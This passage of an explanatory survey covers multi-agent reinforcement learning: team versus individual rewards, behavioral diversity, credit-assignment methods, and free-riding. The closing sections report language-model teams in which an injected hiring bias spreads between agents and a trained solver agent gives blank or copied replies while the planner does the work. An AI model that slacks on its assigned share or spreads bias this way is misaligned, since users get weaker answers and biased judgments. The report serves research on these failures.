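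The other possible reason was poor credit assignment, since robots that had not helped with a large token still scored for it. The researchers therefore gave 5 points to each of the two carriers instead of 1 point to each of the ten robots, which left the token's total value at 10. Non-identical robots now did better under individual selection than under team selection, but still not as well as identical robots. Waibel and colleagues suggest that evolving to coordinate with nine different partners that change every generation is harder than with nine copies.

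In a further experiment, Waibel and colleagues evolved differing robots under individual selection in the altruistic task. For 300 generations, only the robots that carried a large token scored for it, and by then the robots were collecting mainly large tokens. The researchers then changed only how the points were divided, going back to giving every teammate a point for each large token. By generation 500 the robots were collecting mainly small tokens, and the team's score had fallen.

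None of the three tasks rewarded specialists, so these experiments don't show that identical robots are better in general. The finding that the level of selection doesn't matter for identical robots doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where agents with shared weights can still have a conflict of interest. Evolution tests a whole team of clones at once. In the four-agent contribution game, clones that contribute get 1 each and clones that withhold get 0, so either kind of selection favors contributing. Reinforcement learning with individual rewards usually credits each copy's action with that copy's own reward. A copy that contributes gets 0.5 less than it would have by withholding, so the shared network learns to withhold, and all the copies end up with 0.

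### Why a shared network pulls agents together

Suppose one player on a simulated football team learns that running to the ball earns reward. If the players share parameters, this lesson changes the weights they all use, so the others also become more likely to run to the ball when they see something similar. With separate networks, the lesson would stay with the first player. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows the result of sharing in Google Research Football, where players with shared weights crowd around the ball and compete for it.

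The crowd resembles Balch's team of four forwards but has a different cause, because these players had a team reward. Even when a reward has a positive heterogeneity gain, agents may not specialize if the network they share makes it hard for them to behave differently.

Giving each copy an index number or role partly solves this problem. But the network must learn to let that small part of its input change its whole output, which can be difficult.

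Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2025), in *System Neural Diversity*, tested this with four agents steering a rowboat, two on each side. The agents knew which way the boat was pointing and which way it should point, but not which side they were on. To turn the boat, the two sides must push in opposite directions, but copies of one network all push the same way, so the turning forces cancel. Giving each agent an index let the copies tell themselves apart, but they settled on a mediocre solution. Bettini and colleagues think this is probably because the network had to switch so abruptly between the two roles.

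Copies of one network can sometimes infer their roles without an index. In another of these tasks, two identical robots joined by a rigid bar with an off-center weight had to steer the bar through a gap. Robots with copies of one network did this as well as robots with separate networks, because they could infer from their observations which end they were on. When the researchers added noise to the observations after training, the copies' performance fell more than that of the separate networks.

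Agents that share weights can also rely on cues that work only in training. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained five-player soccer teams in which one player was big and slow, others were small and fast, and the rest were in between. All the teams started from the same formation during training. When the researchers instead lined the players up in random order, players with their own weights kept to the roles that suited their bodies, but players with shared weights all followed the same strategy because they had been inferring their roles from where they started.

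### Paying agents to be different

Li and colleagues added a reward for being recognizable. They based it on the mutual information between an agent's identity and its trajectory, which is the sequence of things it observes and does:

I(τ; id) = H(τ) − H(τ | id)

Here τ is the trajectory, id is the agent's identity, and H is entropy, a measure of variety. H(τ) is the variety of trajectories across the team, and H(τ | id) is the variety that remains once we know which agent produced the trajectory. The difference is large when the team does many different things but each agent is predictable. For a team of four, it is 0 bits if all the agents behave alike and 2 bits, the maximum, if we can always tell from a trajectory which agent produced it.

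The exact quantity is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues used an approximation with two parts. An agent earns one bonus when its choice of actions differs from the team's average in the same situation, and another when knowing its identity makes its next observation easier to predict. They multiplied the total bonus by a weight and added it to the team reward.

Li and colleagues also gave each agent a small network of its own. The agent estimated the value of its actions by adding this network's output to that of a network all the agents shared. A penalty kept the individual outputs small, so that agents would differ only where that was useful. In a maze game with food in four rooms, the individual networks had the most influence in the center and the corridors, where the agents had to choose different rooms. Inside the rooms, where every agent had the same job of finding food, the shared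 network dominated.

This method did better than four earlier ones in three football scenarios and on four very difficult StarCraft maps. On two easier maps, it did about as well. On one of the difficult maps, six units face 24 enemies and would lose if they attacked together. One unit learned to lure most of the enemies away. It died, but gave its teammates time to defeat some of the others.

Li and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. The football team got worse when they removed any part of the bonus, and also when they removed the penalty on individual differences, which suggests that agents can become too different to cooperate. In the most informative test, they kept the bonus but replaced the individual networks with a single shared network and an index. This did acceptably on the StarCraft map, but in football it did even worse than QPLEX,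 the older method they had built on. The bonus for being different was evidently of little use in football without separate weights to produce the differences.

The bonus also has a drawback, because agents trained with it no longer maximize the team reward alone and may give up some of it to become more recognizable. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that such bonuses can change which policy is best and may need extensive retuning for each new task. They also point out that the designer doesn't find out how diverse the agents have become.

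### Measuring diversity

System Neural Diversity (SND) addresses this last problem. To compute it, we take a set of observations that the agents met while acting, and work out how each agent would respond to every one of them, including those that only its teammates met. The responses are probability distributions over actions. The Wasserstein distance, W₂, tells us roughly how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. For a single action with normal distributions, it is

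W₂ = √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²)

where μ is the average action and σ is its spread. The distance between two agents is the average of W₂ over all the observations, and SND is the average distance over all pairs of agents. Unlike social entropy, it doesn't rise just because the team gains another member that is equally different from the rest.

In the rowboat task, each agent can push with a force between −1 and 1. Under the best policy, agents on one side push at 1 and agents on the other push at −1, so the forces differ by 2 for a pair on opposite sides and by 0 for a pair on the same side. Four of the six pairs are on opposite sides, which gives an SND of 4 × 2 / 6, or about 1.33.

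Bettini, Shankar and Prorok used the measure to show that rewards can make agents alike even when they share no weights. Four agents with separate networks each earned an individual reward for approaching an assigned goal. Agents with different goals ended up between 1.3 and 1.5 apart, while agents with the same goal ended up no more than 0.15 apart. When all four had the same goal, they learned almost the same policy, and copies of one network did equally well with much less training time.

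Separate weights therefore allow agents to differ, but their networks can still become nearly identical if the rewards favor the same behavior from every agent. Shared weights can keep agents alike even when the reward favors specialists, as in the rowboat task. The contribution of each cause depends on the task, so no general percentage would be meaningful.

### Setting diversity directly

Diversity Control (DiCo), the method that Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok propose, sets SND to a chosen value without adding anything to the reward. Each agent's policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual deviation:

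π_i(o) = π_h(o) + (SND_des / SND_now) × π_h,i(o)

Here o is the observation, π_h is the shared part, π_h,i is agent i's deviation, SND_des is the diversity the designer wants, and SND_now is the diversity of the deviations before rescaling. Suppose two agents' deviations are 0.1 and −0.1, which are 0.2 apart. If the designer wants an SND of 1, the method multiplies both by 5, giving 0.5 and −0.5. The shared part is the same for both agents, so it cancels out when we compare the agents.

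Bettini and colleagues prove that the rescaled policies have exactly the chosen diversity. In practice, the algorithm estimates SND_now from recent observations and updates the estimate as the deviations change. The method fixes only the average diversity, so the agents still learn in which situations to differ and how. If the chosen diversity is 0, the agents become copies of one network.

The reward stays the same, but the method restricts which policies the agents can learn, so a badly chosen setting can make them perform worse. In the rowboat task, agents did best with the calculated value of 1.33 and worse with 0.5 or 2. Agents with separate networks and no control found a similar solution, but more slowly. Few tasks allow such an exact calculation, but a designer can instead set only a minimum, or train teams at several levels and compare them. The method needs continuous actions, such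 as forces, so it can't be applied as it stands to agents that choose among words.

### Sparse rewards, disruptions and soccer

*The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* applies these methods to several tasks, all with a team reward. It therefore varies how much the agents can differ while keeping the reward scheme constant.

One task adapts the maze game that Li and colleagues used. Four agents start at a crossing and can see only their immediate surroundings. The team earns a reward only when an agent eats food at the end of one of four corridors. The longest corridor is three times as long as the shortest. When the agents were copies of one network with no index to distinguish them, they all headed for the same food. Adding an index helped, but the copies still learned more slowly and ended with less reward than agents that had to maintain a high minimum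 diversity. Only the high-diversity teams found the food at the end of the longest corridor.

A diversity requirement is valuable when rewards are sparse, because it sends agents in different directions before there is any reward to learn from. Until some agent reaches the food, the reward gives the team no reason to explore the corridor that leads to it. Such a requirement should help much less where good solutions don't need agents to spread out.

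Another task tested how teams cope with disruptions. Two robots of different sizes, linked by a joint, had to pass through a wall with two gaps. At first both gaps were wide enough for either robot, and teams with a shared network and teams with separate networks both learned the task. After 100 rounds of training, Bettini and colleagues narrowed one gap so that the larger robot no longer fitted. Success rates fell to about half for both kinds of team. Teams with separate networks gradually learned to send the larger robot through the wider gap, but teams with a shared network never did.

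The researchers widened the gap again at round 700, and both teams returned to their original performance. The teams now earned the same reward, but the separate networks' SND remained high. When the gap narrowed again at round 900, the team with separate networks performed just as well, while the team with the shared network failed as often as before. Bettini and colleagues call this latent resilience, because the team had kept a skill that no longer showed in its reward.

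A similar experiment in *System Neural Diversity* suggests a more cautious reading. Two robots had to fly in formation against a wind, and one could shelter the other. Only the team with separate networks learned to use the shelter. But the robots could not observe which one they were, so copies of one network had no way to assign the roles. The comparison therefore shows the disadvantage of shared weights when agents have no identity input, and giving each robot an index might have reduced it.

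In five-a-side soccer, teams with controlled diversity developed a goalkeeper even though the players had identical bodies. In the version without kicking, their average score was nearly 1, where 1 means scoring in every match, compared with 0.75 for teams with shared weights. In the version with kicking, teams with separate networks and no diversity control became extremely diverse and failed to learn the game. The best team with controlled diversity played the best team with shared weights 10,000 times, won 50.6 percent of the matches, and drew or lost the rest.

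More diversity can make a team less safe. Bettini and colleagues warn that highly specialized agents can't easily swap roles, so a team may fail if it loses the only agent that can do a particular task.

### Language models that read one another's answers

Two studies from 2026 found that teams of language models converge as they interact. Apart from one condition in the later part of the second study, the researchers didn't train the teams, so the convergence shows that sameness can have a cause other than the reward scheme. Neither study compared team rewards with individual rewards, so they don't show which would make language models more alike.

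Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave several agents the same case to judge over five rounds. Each agent had its own persona, such as a security reviewer or a readability reviewer, and gave a numerical score with reasons. Before each new round, the agents received the results of the previous one. Ganesh and colleagues define three signs of homogenization:

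- Conformity means that the variance of the agents' scores falls from one round to the next.
- Polarization means that the average score moves closer to either end of the scale.
- Inertia means that the average score changes less in each round than in the round before.

Suppose three reviewers score a paper 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, then 6, 7 and 8, then 7, 7 and 8. The variance falls from 2.67 to 0.67 to 0.22, which is conformity. The average rises from 6 to 7 to 7.33. Its move toward the top of the scale is polarization, and the smaller size of the second rise is inertia.

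All three signs appeared in code generation, hiring and peer review. In most settings, the variance fell to half its initial value or less, and the average moved by up to half a point. Changes in the last round were less than about a fifth the size of those in the first. These numbers alone don't prove a failure, because a panel that discusses a case and agrees on the right answer would produce the same pattern. Whether it was a failure depends on what happened in each application.

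For code generation, one agent wrote programs and four others reviewed them. Discussion reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers judged ready to use, some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds. Several of these, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another website, increased with many different models.

Ganesh and colleagues had four agents assess résumés that differed only in details suggesting the applicant's gender or ethnicity. They told one agent to favor stereotypical candidates for two rounds, then removed the instruction. By then the bias had spread to the other agents, and it persisted. They also tested peer review, using 1,950 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The gap between research areas' average scores widened over the rounds, and the same areas were disadvantaged with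 every model.

Running each system ten times with different random seeds changed the individual scores but not the pattern of flaws and biases. Building teams from models by different developers didn't remove the pattern either. If shared weights were the main cause, the mixed teams should have done much better. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that models from different families often have the same blind spots, which discussion then reinforces.

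### Conversations that stop going anywhere

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another for up to 1,000 rounds, with no task, roles or reward. They measured the range of ideas in the whole conversation, which is not behavioral diversity as defined earlier because it doesn't compare the agents with one another.

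The models kept using new words, but the meaning of their text soon stopped moving away from where it began. The last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten, on a scale where 0 means the same meaning. Kong and colleagues also compared model conversations with Reddit discussions of the same length on the same six topics. The human discussions moved an average of 0.51 from their starting point, and the model conversations moved 0.37.

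During "semantic collapse", each conversation narrowed, but different models converged on partly different content. A classifier could still tell which of five models had produced a conversation, usually with high confidence.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of intervention, and none reliably restored a wider range of coherent ideas. At the highest setting for randomness in word choice, the model Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words as at the lowest, but the meaning of its conversations shifted even less. Neither mixing models nor reducing their tendency to agree with one another reliably helped. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could have missed small improvements.

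A single model that kept reading its own output slowed down in the same way, so the narrowing doesn't require several agents, or even two copies of the same weights. Kong and colleagues suspect that it happens because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, which makes similar text more likely. In one small model, they found that components that retrieve and repeat earlier sequences became more active as the conversation went on. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it for the other models.

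In one of the 13 interventions, Kong and colleagues changed the reward, using GRPO to train a small model, Qwen-7B, to produce more diverse output. Conversations then became more different from one another, the only statistically reliable increase in the study. But this was because the model repeated nonsense that differed from one conversation to the next. The range of ideas within a conversation did not reliably increase, so the diversity reward did not really reverse the collapse.

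An agent trained with Li and colleagues' bonus could also make itself recognizable by doing something useless. But in football, the team would score fewer goals if its players differed in useless ways, and the penalty on individual differences discouraged this further. Kong and colleagues' conversations involved no task that the nonsense could disrupt.

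## Why do agents free-ride when all receive the same reward?

An agent that receives the whole team reward may still contribute little, either because it can't detect the effect of its own effort or because it alone bears the downside of that effort.

### How teammates drown out an agent's effect

Suppose the team reward is the sum of N contributions, one from each agent:

R = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N

While the agents explore, their contributions vary independently from trial to trial, each with variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add up, so R has variance Nσ² and each agent accounts for 1/N of it. An agent's own behavior therefore produces 25 percent of the variance in its reward in a team of four, but only 1 percent in a team of a hundred.

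In a large team, a good action often coincides with a bad trial for the others, and the training algorithm then makes the good action less likely. Over many trials these mistakes cancel out, so the agent improves on average, but the number of trials it needs grows roughly in proportion to N. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for the variance of one agent's policy update:

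Var(update) ≈ σ²_self + (N − 1) × σ²_others

Here σ²_self comes from the agent's own exploration and σ²_others from each teammate's exploration. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) proves that the information in the team reward about one agent's actions falls to zero as the team grows. The paper uses this result to explain why several small teams can do better than one large one.

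Extra agents can also make rewards rarer. If a team earns a reward only when every agent picks the right one of two actions, three agents choosing at random succeed on average once in 8 trials, and ten agents succeed once in 1,024. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) analyzes a simple game with two actions per agent. In that game, the chance that a single trial moves the policies in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

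### The lazy agent

Noise slows an agent's learning, but it doesn't explain why the agent would stop trying. In 2017, Sunehag and colleagues trained a single learner to control two agents using a team reward, and often ended up with one active agent and one that did very little. They explained that one agent happens to learn something useful first. When the second agent explores, it gets in the first one's way and the team reward falls, so the second agent learns to stop exploring.

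They illustrated this with a two-player soccer team. Suppose the stronger player scores with half of its shots and the weaker player with a tenth. Whenever the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team's expected goals fall from 0.5 to 0.1. The weaker player therefore learns to pass and never gets the practice that might have made it a good shooter.

The player needs a reason to practice shooting, because passing is the better choice at its current level of skill. More data would not change that, and a perfect measure of its contribution would only confirm that each shot leaves the team 0.4 goals worse off. OpenAI may have given its Dota 2 agents such a reason by starting training with a low weight on the team reward, which let each agent earn something for its own fighting skills.

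### Partners who split their output

Economists studied free-riding in teams decades earlier, but with people who knew perfectly well what their effort achieved. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered partners who can observe their total output but not one another's effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on the argument, gives partner i's payoff as

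s_i(x) − v_i(a_i)

where x is the team's output, s_i(x) is the partner's share of it, a_i is the partner's effort and v_i(a_i) is what that effort costs the partner.

Suppose four partners each produce one unit of output per unit of effort, and an effort of a costs a partner a²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then a and its marginal output is 1, so the group does best if each partner chooses a = 1. But if they split the output equally, each partner gets only a quarter of any extra output and stops at a = 0.25. Total output is then 1 instead of 4, and each partner ends up with 0.22 after costs instead of 0.5.

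Unequal shares can't solve this. To choose the efficient effort, a partner must gain one unit for each unit that output rises. Four partners would need four units in total, but only one is available. Border's notes extend the proof to sharing rules with sudden jumps, such as fines for missing a target. Since nobody knows who shirked, a fall in output must reduce every partner's share by enough to deter that partner from shirking. The combined losses would have to exceed the output lost, which is impossible if the partners always divide exactly what they produce.

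The partners can avoid this problem by "breaking the budget", which means letting some of the output go to somebody else. Suppose each partner receives 0.6 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs each partner 0.5, so each does best to work if the others do. An outsider keeps the remaining 1.6, or everything if the team falls short. Holmstrom saw running such schemes as a new role for the principal, and as an advantage that firms with an owner have over partnerships. But the scheme doesn't guarantee effort. If the other three do nothing, reaching the target alone would cost the fourth partner 8 for a reward of 0.6, so it is also stable for all four to do nothing.

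The theorem depends on output being a single number. *Joint Production in Teams* shows that partners can usually divide all of their output among themselves and still work efficiently if that output has enough measurable dimensions. For three or more partners who each choose a single level of effort, two dimensions are enough.

### Copying the reward instead of splitting it

A designer can give every agent the whole team reward, because reward in a computer program, unlike money, needn't be split among them. Each agent then gains one unit of reward for every unit the team's result improves, as Holmstrom's efficient solution requires. If the agents bear no costs of their own, they have no conflict of interest.

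Designers often penalize agents for their own effort, however. A length penalty, for example, subtracts some reward for each token that a language-model agent writes. Suppose a team of four answers 60 percent of questions correctly, or 90 percent if one agent checks the answer. The agent that checks loses 0.1 to the length penalty, and a second check adds nothing. If every agent receives the full team reward of 1 for each correct answer, an agent that checks gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 if nobody checks. But it gets 0.9 if a teammate checks instead, so each agent does best when another does the checking.

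If the designer divides the team reward by four before subtracting the penalty, an agent gains 0.075 from checking but loses 0.1 to the penalty, so no agent checks. Averaging the team reward is harmless when effort carries no penalty, but once each agent bears its own penalty for effort, averaging recreates the free-riding problem in Holmstrom's partnership.

The designer could instead penalize every agent for the total length of the team's output. Agents would then have nothing to gain by leaving work to others, but each agent's reward would also vary with how much its teammates wrote.

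### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward makes an agent's effect easier to detect. HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer (2016), in *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems*, define it as

D_i = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + c_i)

Here z is everything the agents did, G is the team's result, and z₋ᵢ + c_i is the same situation with agent i's part replaced by a fixed default, such as doing nothing. The subtracted result doesn't depend on agent i's action, so any action that raises D_i raises the team's result by the same amount. If the contributions add up and the default contributes nothing, D_i equals x_i and the teammates' noise disappears.

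Suppose three agents each choose a task, and the team earns 1 for every distinct task it covers. Agents 1 and 2 choose task A, agent 3 chooses task B, and no agent chooses task C. Under the team reward, each agent gets 2. Without agent 1, the team would still earn 2 because agent 2 covers A, so agent 1's difference reward is 2 − 2 = 0. Agent 2's is also 0. Without agent 3, the team would earn only 1, so agent 3's difference reward is 2 − 1 = 1.

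If agent 1 now moves to C, its difference reward rises from 0 to 1. Its team reward would also have risen by 1, from 2 to 3, so the difference reward doesn't give it a stronger incentive to move. More generally, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on an agent's own output leaves the average direction of its learning unchanged, so the subtraction can help only by reducing noise.

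Reducing noise can make learning much faster. With 16 more agents in the example, each succeeding at a separate task half the time, their results give the team reward a standard deviation of 2, twice the effect of agent 1's move. Agent 1 would need about 32 trials on each of A and C before the difference in average team reward reached two standard errors. Its difference reward is always 0 on A and 1 on C, so one trial of each is enough. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiments with language models, agents with a contribution signal learned faster than agents with a shared reward in teams of nine, but not in teams of three.

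Better credit assignment can therefore create diversity by helping redundant agents find uncovered tasks sooner. A cruder individual reward could prevent this. For example, if each agent earned 1 whenever its own task was covered, agent 1 would earn 1 on either A or C, so it would have no reason to move.

Kaminka and Douchan (2025), in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, found a connection between credit and diversity in robots that collect items and learn how to react when they are about to collide. They first rewarded each robot for losing little of its own time to collisions. Some robots learned to save time at the expense of others, which could make the whole swarm do worse. The researchers then rewarded each robot for its estimated effect on the swarm, compared with a hypothetical swarm without that robot. In general, the swarms did best when their robots learned to react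 to collisions in different ways. But because the first reward was selfish, the second changed the robots' incentives as well as the noise in their rewards, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Using a critic to imagine the alternative

A difference reward can be uninformative when the default action is doing nothing. HolmesParker and colleagues studied networks of faulty sensors that each switch on or off so that the errors of the active ones cancel. A sensor that is off always gets a difference reward of 0, whether or not switching off was the right choice. So they also tried subtracting the average result over all the sensor's possible actions.

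Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, use a similar average but estimate it with a critic, a neural network that learns to predict the team's future reward from the situation and all the agents' actions. Their method, COMA, uses the critic only during training. It scores agent i's action as

A_i = Q(s, u) − Σ π_i(u′) × Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, u′))

where s is the situation, u is what all the agents did, u₋ᵢ is what the teammates did, and Q is the critic's prediction. The sum runs over every action u′ that agent i could have taken, weighted by the probability π_i(u′) that its policy assigns to that action. It is the result the critic would expect if agent i chose again while its teammates did the same as before.

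In the three-task example, suppose agent 1 picks each task a third of the time, while its teammates work on A and B. The team earns 2 if agent 1 picks A, 2 if it picks B and 3 if it picks C, for an average of 2.33. The reward is therefore 0.33 below average when agent 1 picks A or B and 0.67 above average when it picks C, so learning moves it toward C.

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles, with 35 training runs for each method and map. On a map with five marines on each side, COMA won 81 percent of games. A version with the same kind of critic but a baseline that ignored individual actions won 71 percent. COMA's win rate was higher on all four maps, by 4 to 10 percentage points, though the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped on three of them.

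### Learning a value for each agent

Value decomposition does without explicit counterfactuals. Each agent has a function that scores its own actions, and training adjusts all these functions together until their combined output predicts the team's future reward. Sunehag and colleagues used a simple sum in their value-decomposition networks (VDN):

Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N

If each agent picks its highest-scoring action, the total score is also as high as possible, so the agents can act separately after training. Agents trained this way did much better than those under a single controller. In the hardest task, where two agents had to fetch items through one narrow corridor, one agent could still become lazy unless the two shared weights. Sharing weights let the idle agent learn from the active one's experience.

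Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a more flexible combination. Their method, QMIX, requires only that raising one agent's score never lowers the total:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

A mixing network combines the scores using weights that can't be negative. The weights depend on the state of the whole environment, which the agents can't see when they act. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network.

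Suppose two agents each choose between actions A and B. Both receive 0 if they both choose A, 1 if they choose differently and 8 if they both choose B. Switching from A to B raises the reward by 1 if the partner chooses A and by 7 if the partner chooses B, so VDN, which adds a separate score for each agent, cannot match these rewards. If it weights all combinations equally, its closest estimates are −1.5, 2.5 and 6.5. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly because B is better for each agent whatever the other chooses. Rashid and colleagues found that QMIX also outperformed VDN and COMA in StarCraft, especially on the harder maps.

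But QMIX can't represent rewards where an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as is often the case when agents need to divide up work. If two agents earn 2 for taking different tasks and 1 for taking the same one, each should take the task the other doesn't. While both choose at random, either task earns an average of 1.5, and VDN's best estimate is 1.5 for every combination. Its estimates then don't favor splitting up, although a chance imbalance in training may lead the agents to start choosing different tasks.

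Interactions like this can also make QMIX choose the wrong action. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses a game in which two agents each choose between one risky action and two safe ones. They earn 8 if both take the risky action, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. With a partner who picks among the three at random, the risky action earns −5.3 on average and each safe action earns −4. QMIX learns to choose a safe action and values the best combination at −12 instead of 8. *Weighted QMIX* addresses this by giving promising combinations more weight in training. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) describes other attempts to get around the restriction, including QPLEX, which separates the value of the situation from the advantage of the agents' joint action.

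### Shapley values

In the three-task example, the difference rewards add up to 1 although the team earned 2. Neither agent on A gets any credit, because either could leave without loss. Shapley values, an idea from cooperative game theory, divide the whole result among the agents. Imagine building the team one agent at a time, and record how much each agent adds when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average addition over all the orders in which the team could form:

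φ_i = average over all orders of [G(S ∪ {i}) − G(S)]

where S is the set of agents that joined before agent i. Whichever agent on A joins first adds 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. Agent 3 always adds 1.

| | Agent 1 (on A) | Agent 2 (on A) | Agent 3 (on B) | Agent 1 after moving to C | Agent 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
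| Difference reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| COMA, if each agent picks tasks at random | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The Shapley value gives agent 1 only half of what the team gains from its move. The other half goes to agent 2, which no longer shares the credit for A. An agent rewarded this way may therefore reject a move that helps the team. If covering C were worth only 0.4, the team would still gain 0.4 from the move, but agent 1 would stay on A because moving would lower its Shapley value from 0.5 to 0.4. With the difference reward, agent 1 would move, because its reward would rise from 0 to 0.4. Shapley values may fairly describe who contributed what, but because they split the result, using them as rewards can create the kind of conflict that Holmstrom described.

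Ben-Gal and Tong show how to avoid this. When they calculate what an agent adds, they assume that the agents that haven't joined yet behave as their current policies would on average, rather than deleting them. Each contribution and the Shapley average of the contributions then leave the average direction of learning unchanged.

### What the remedies cost

Calculating difference rewards exactly may take one extra simulation per agent for every result. Shapley values may require the result for every possible subset of the team, or 8 subsets for three agents and over a million for twenty. Foerster and colleagues point out that we can't rerun a StarCraft battle from an arbitrary point with one action changed, and the same is true of the real world. Zhang notes that for language-model agents, a valid comparison may require restoring the whole environment, not just the text so far.

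A critic avoids the reruns but can be wrong, especially about actions the agents have rarely tried. Suppose COMA's critic predicts that the team will earn 1.5 if agent 1 moves to C, when it would actually earn 3. Agent 1's average falls to 1.83, so it scores +0.17 for staying on A and −0.33 for moving. It learns to avoid the uncovered task, which leaves even less data for correcting the critic. Errors that don't depend on the agent's own action still add noise. Ben-Gal and Tong's analysis implies that a badly estimated contribution can be noisier than the shared reward it replaces.

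Larger teams make all this harder. HolmesParker and colleagues worked with up to 10,000 sensors and found that difference rewards alone weren't enough at that scale. They divided the sensors into small teams and gave each team a control agent that decided when it took part. This improved the results and cut the information and computation that each agent needed by up to 99 percent. Rashid and colleagues think a critic that takes in every agent's action becomes impractical with more than a handful of agents. Foerster and colleagues had found that, with up to five agents, exploration was a bigger obstacle than the critic.

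Yang and Liu argue that difference rewards, COMA and value decomposition all leave noise that grows with the size of the team. The example with 16 extra agents shows that this overstates the noise in exact difference rewards when agents' contributions add up. The claim is plausible when agents' effects interact or when a critic has to learn them from the shared reward. Yang and Liu instead use an engineering model. In cloud computing, for example, the model specifies how to balance the load across servers, and each agent learns partly from whether its own action moved the system toward that balance. Their method converged within ten episodes on average with up to 1,500 agents, but it requires a model that already describes a good outcome.

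Credit is hardest to assign when contributions matter only in combination. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents interact, no fixed number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. In the three-task example, the two agents on A together earn 1, the same as either would earn alone. An agent's contribution therefore depends on who else is there, and this can mislead agents that learn at the same time. Either agent on A would gain by moving to C if the other stayed, but if both move, they leave A uncovered and the team still earns only 2.

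Difference rewards give an agent no incentive to go first when a task needs two agents. Suppose two agents can earn 1 by lifting a box together, and neither is at the box. An agent that goes there alone earns a difference reward of 0, the same as if it had stayed away. This reward correctly measures the agent's contribution, but neither agent will learn to go until both happen to try it at the same time.

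## Do teams of language models free-ride in the same way?

Teams of language models can produce lazy agents too. In the best-documented case, a planner and a solver learned from a shared reward, and the planner gradually took over the solver's work. The causes may differ from those in robot and video-game teams, because language models take turns, can copy what their teammates wrote, and often share a single neural network.

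In a typical team, the planner breaks a problem into steps and comments on progress, and the solver does the calculations. They alternate until the planner declares the problem finished and the solver states the answer. ReMA, a system from 2025, runs both agents on one model with different instructions. A program checks the final answer, and GRPO gives every turn in the attempt the same score, whichever agent wrote it. The score does not penalize effort, so the agents have no conflict of interest.

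### A solver that stops solving

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that ReMA's solver often left its replies blank or just summarized the planner's message. In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L occurs twice but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver sent a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the solver gave 2,520 as the answer. The right answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. A team trained with the researchers' own method got it right, because the planner asked which letters were repeated and the solver found both pairs.

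This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected taking turns to discourage laziness because a poor turn can mislead the agents that follow. But taking turns also makes laziness easy, since the solver can repeat an answer the planner has already written down.

To measure how much a turn matters, they hide it. A language model predicts each next word by drawing on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. The researchers block attention to one turn and compare the model's predictions for the next turn with and without it. They use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

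influence = Σ p(x) × log [p(x) / q(x)]

In one direction of the comparison, p(x) is the probability of word x with the turn visible to the model, and q(x) is its probability with the turn hidden. Suppose only two next words are possible. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 with the turn visible and 0.5 each with it hidden, the influence is 0.37. If hiding the turn doesn't change the probabilities, the influence is 0. A copied turn tends to score low because the original is still visible when the copy is hidden.

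An agent can have a lot of influence without being useful, for example by making a confident mistake, and a solver that carefully checks a correct plan and agrees with it may have very little influence. But a large fall in one agent's influence is a good reason to look at what it is writing.

In ReMA, the solver's influence rose slightly at the start of training and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The team's scores on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, changed much less:

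| Team | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0 |
| After training with the shared reward | 74.4 |
| After the same training, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| Fourth configuration, apparently the researchers' full method | 78.4 |

The full method scores 78.6 in the main results. The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 is a difference of three problems, which could easily be chance. The instructions narrowed the gap in influence between the agents, but the solver still had less influence than before training.

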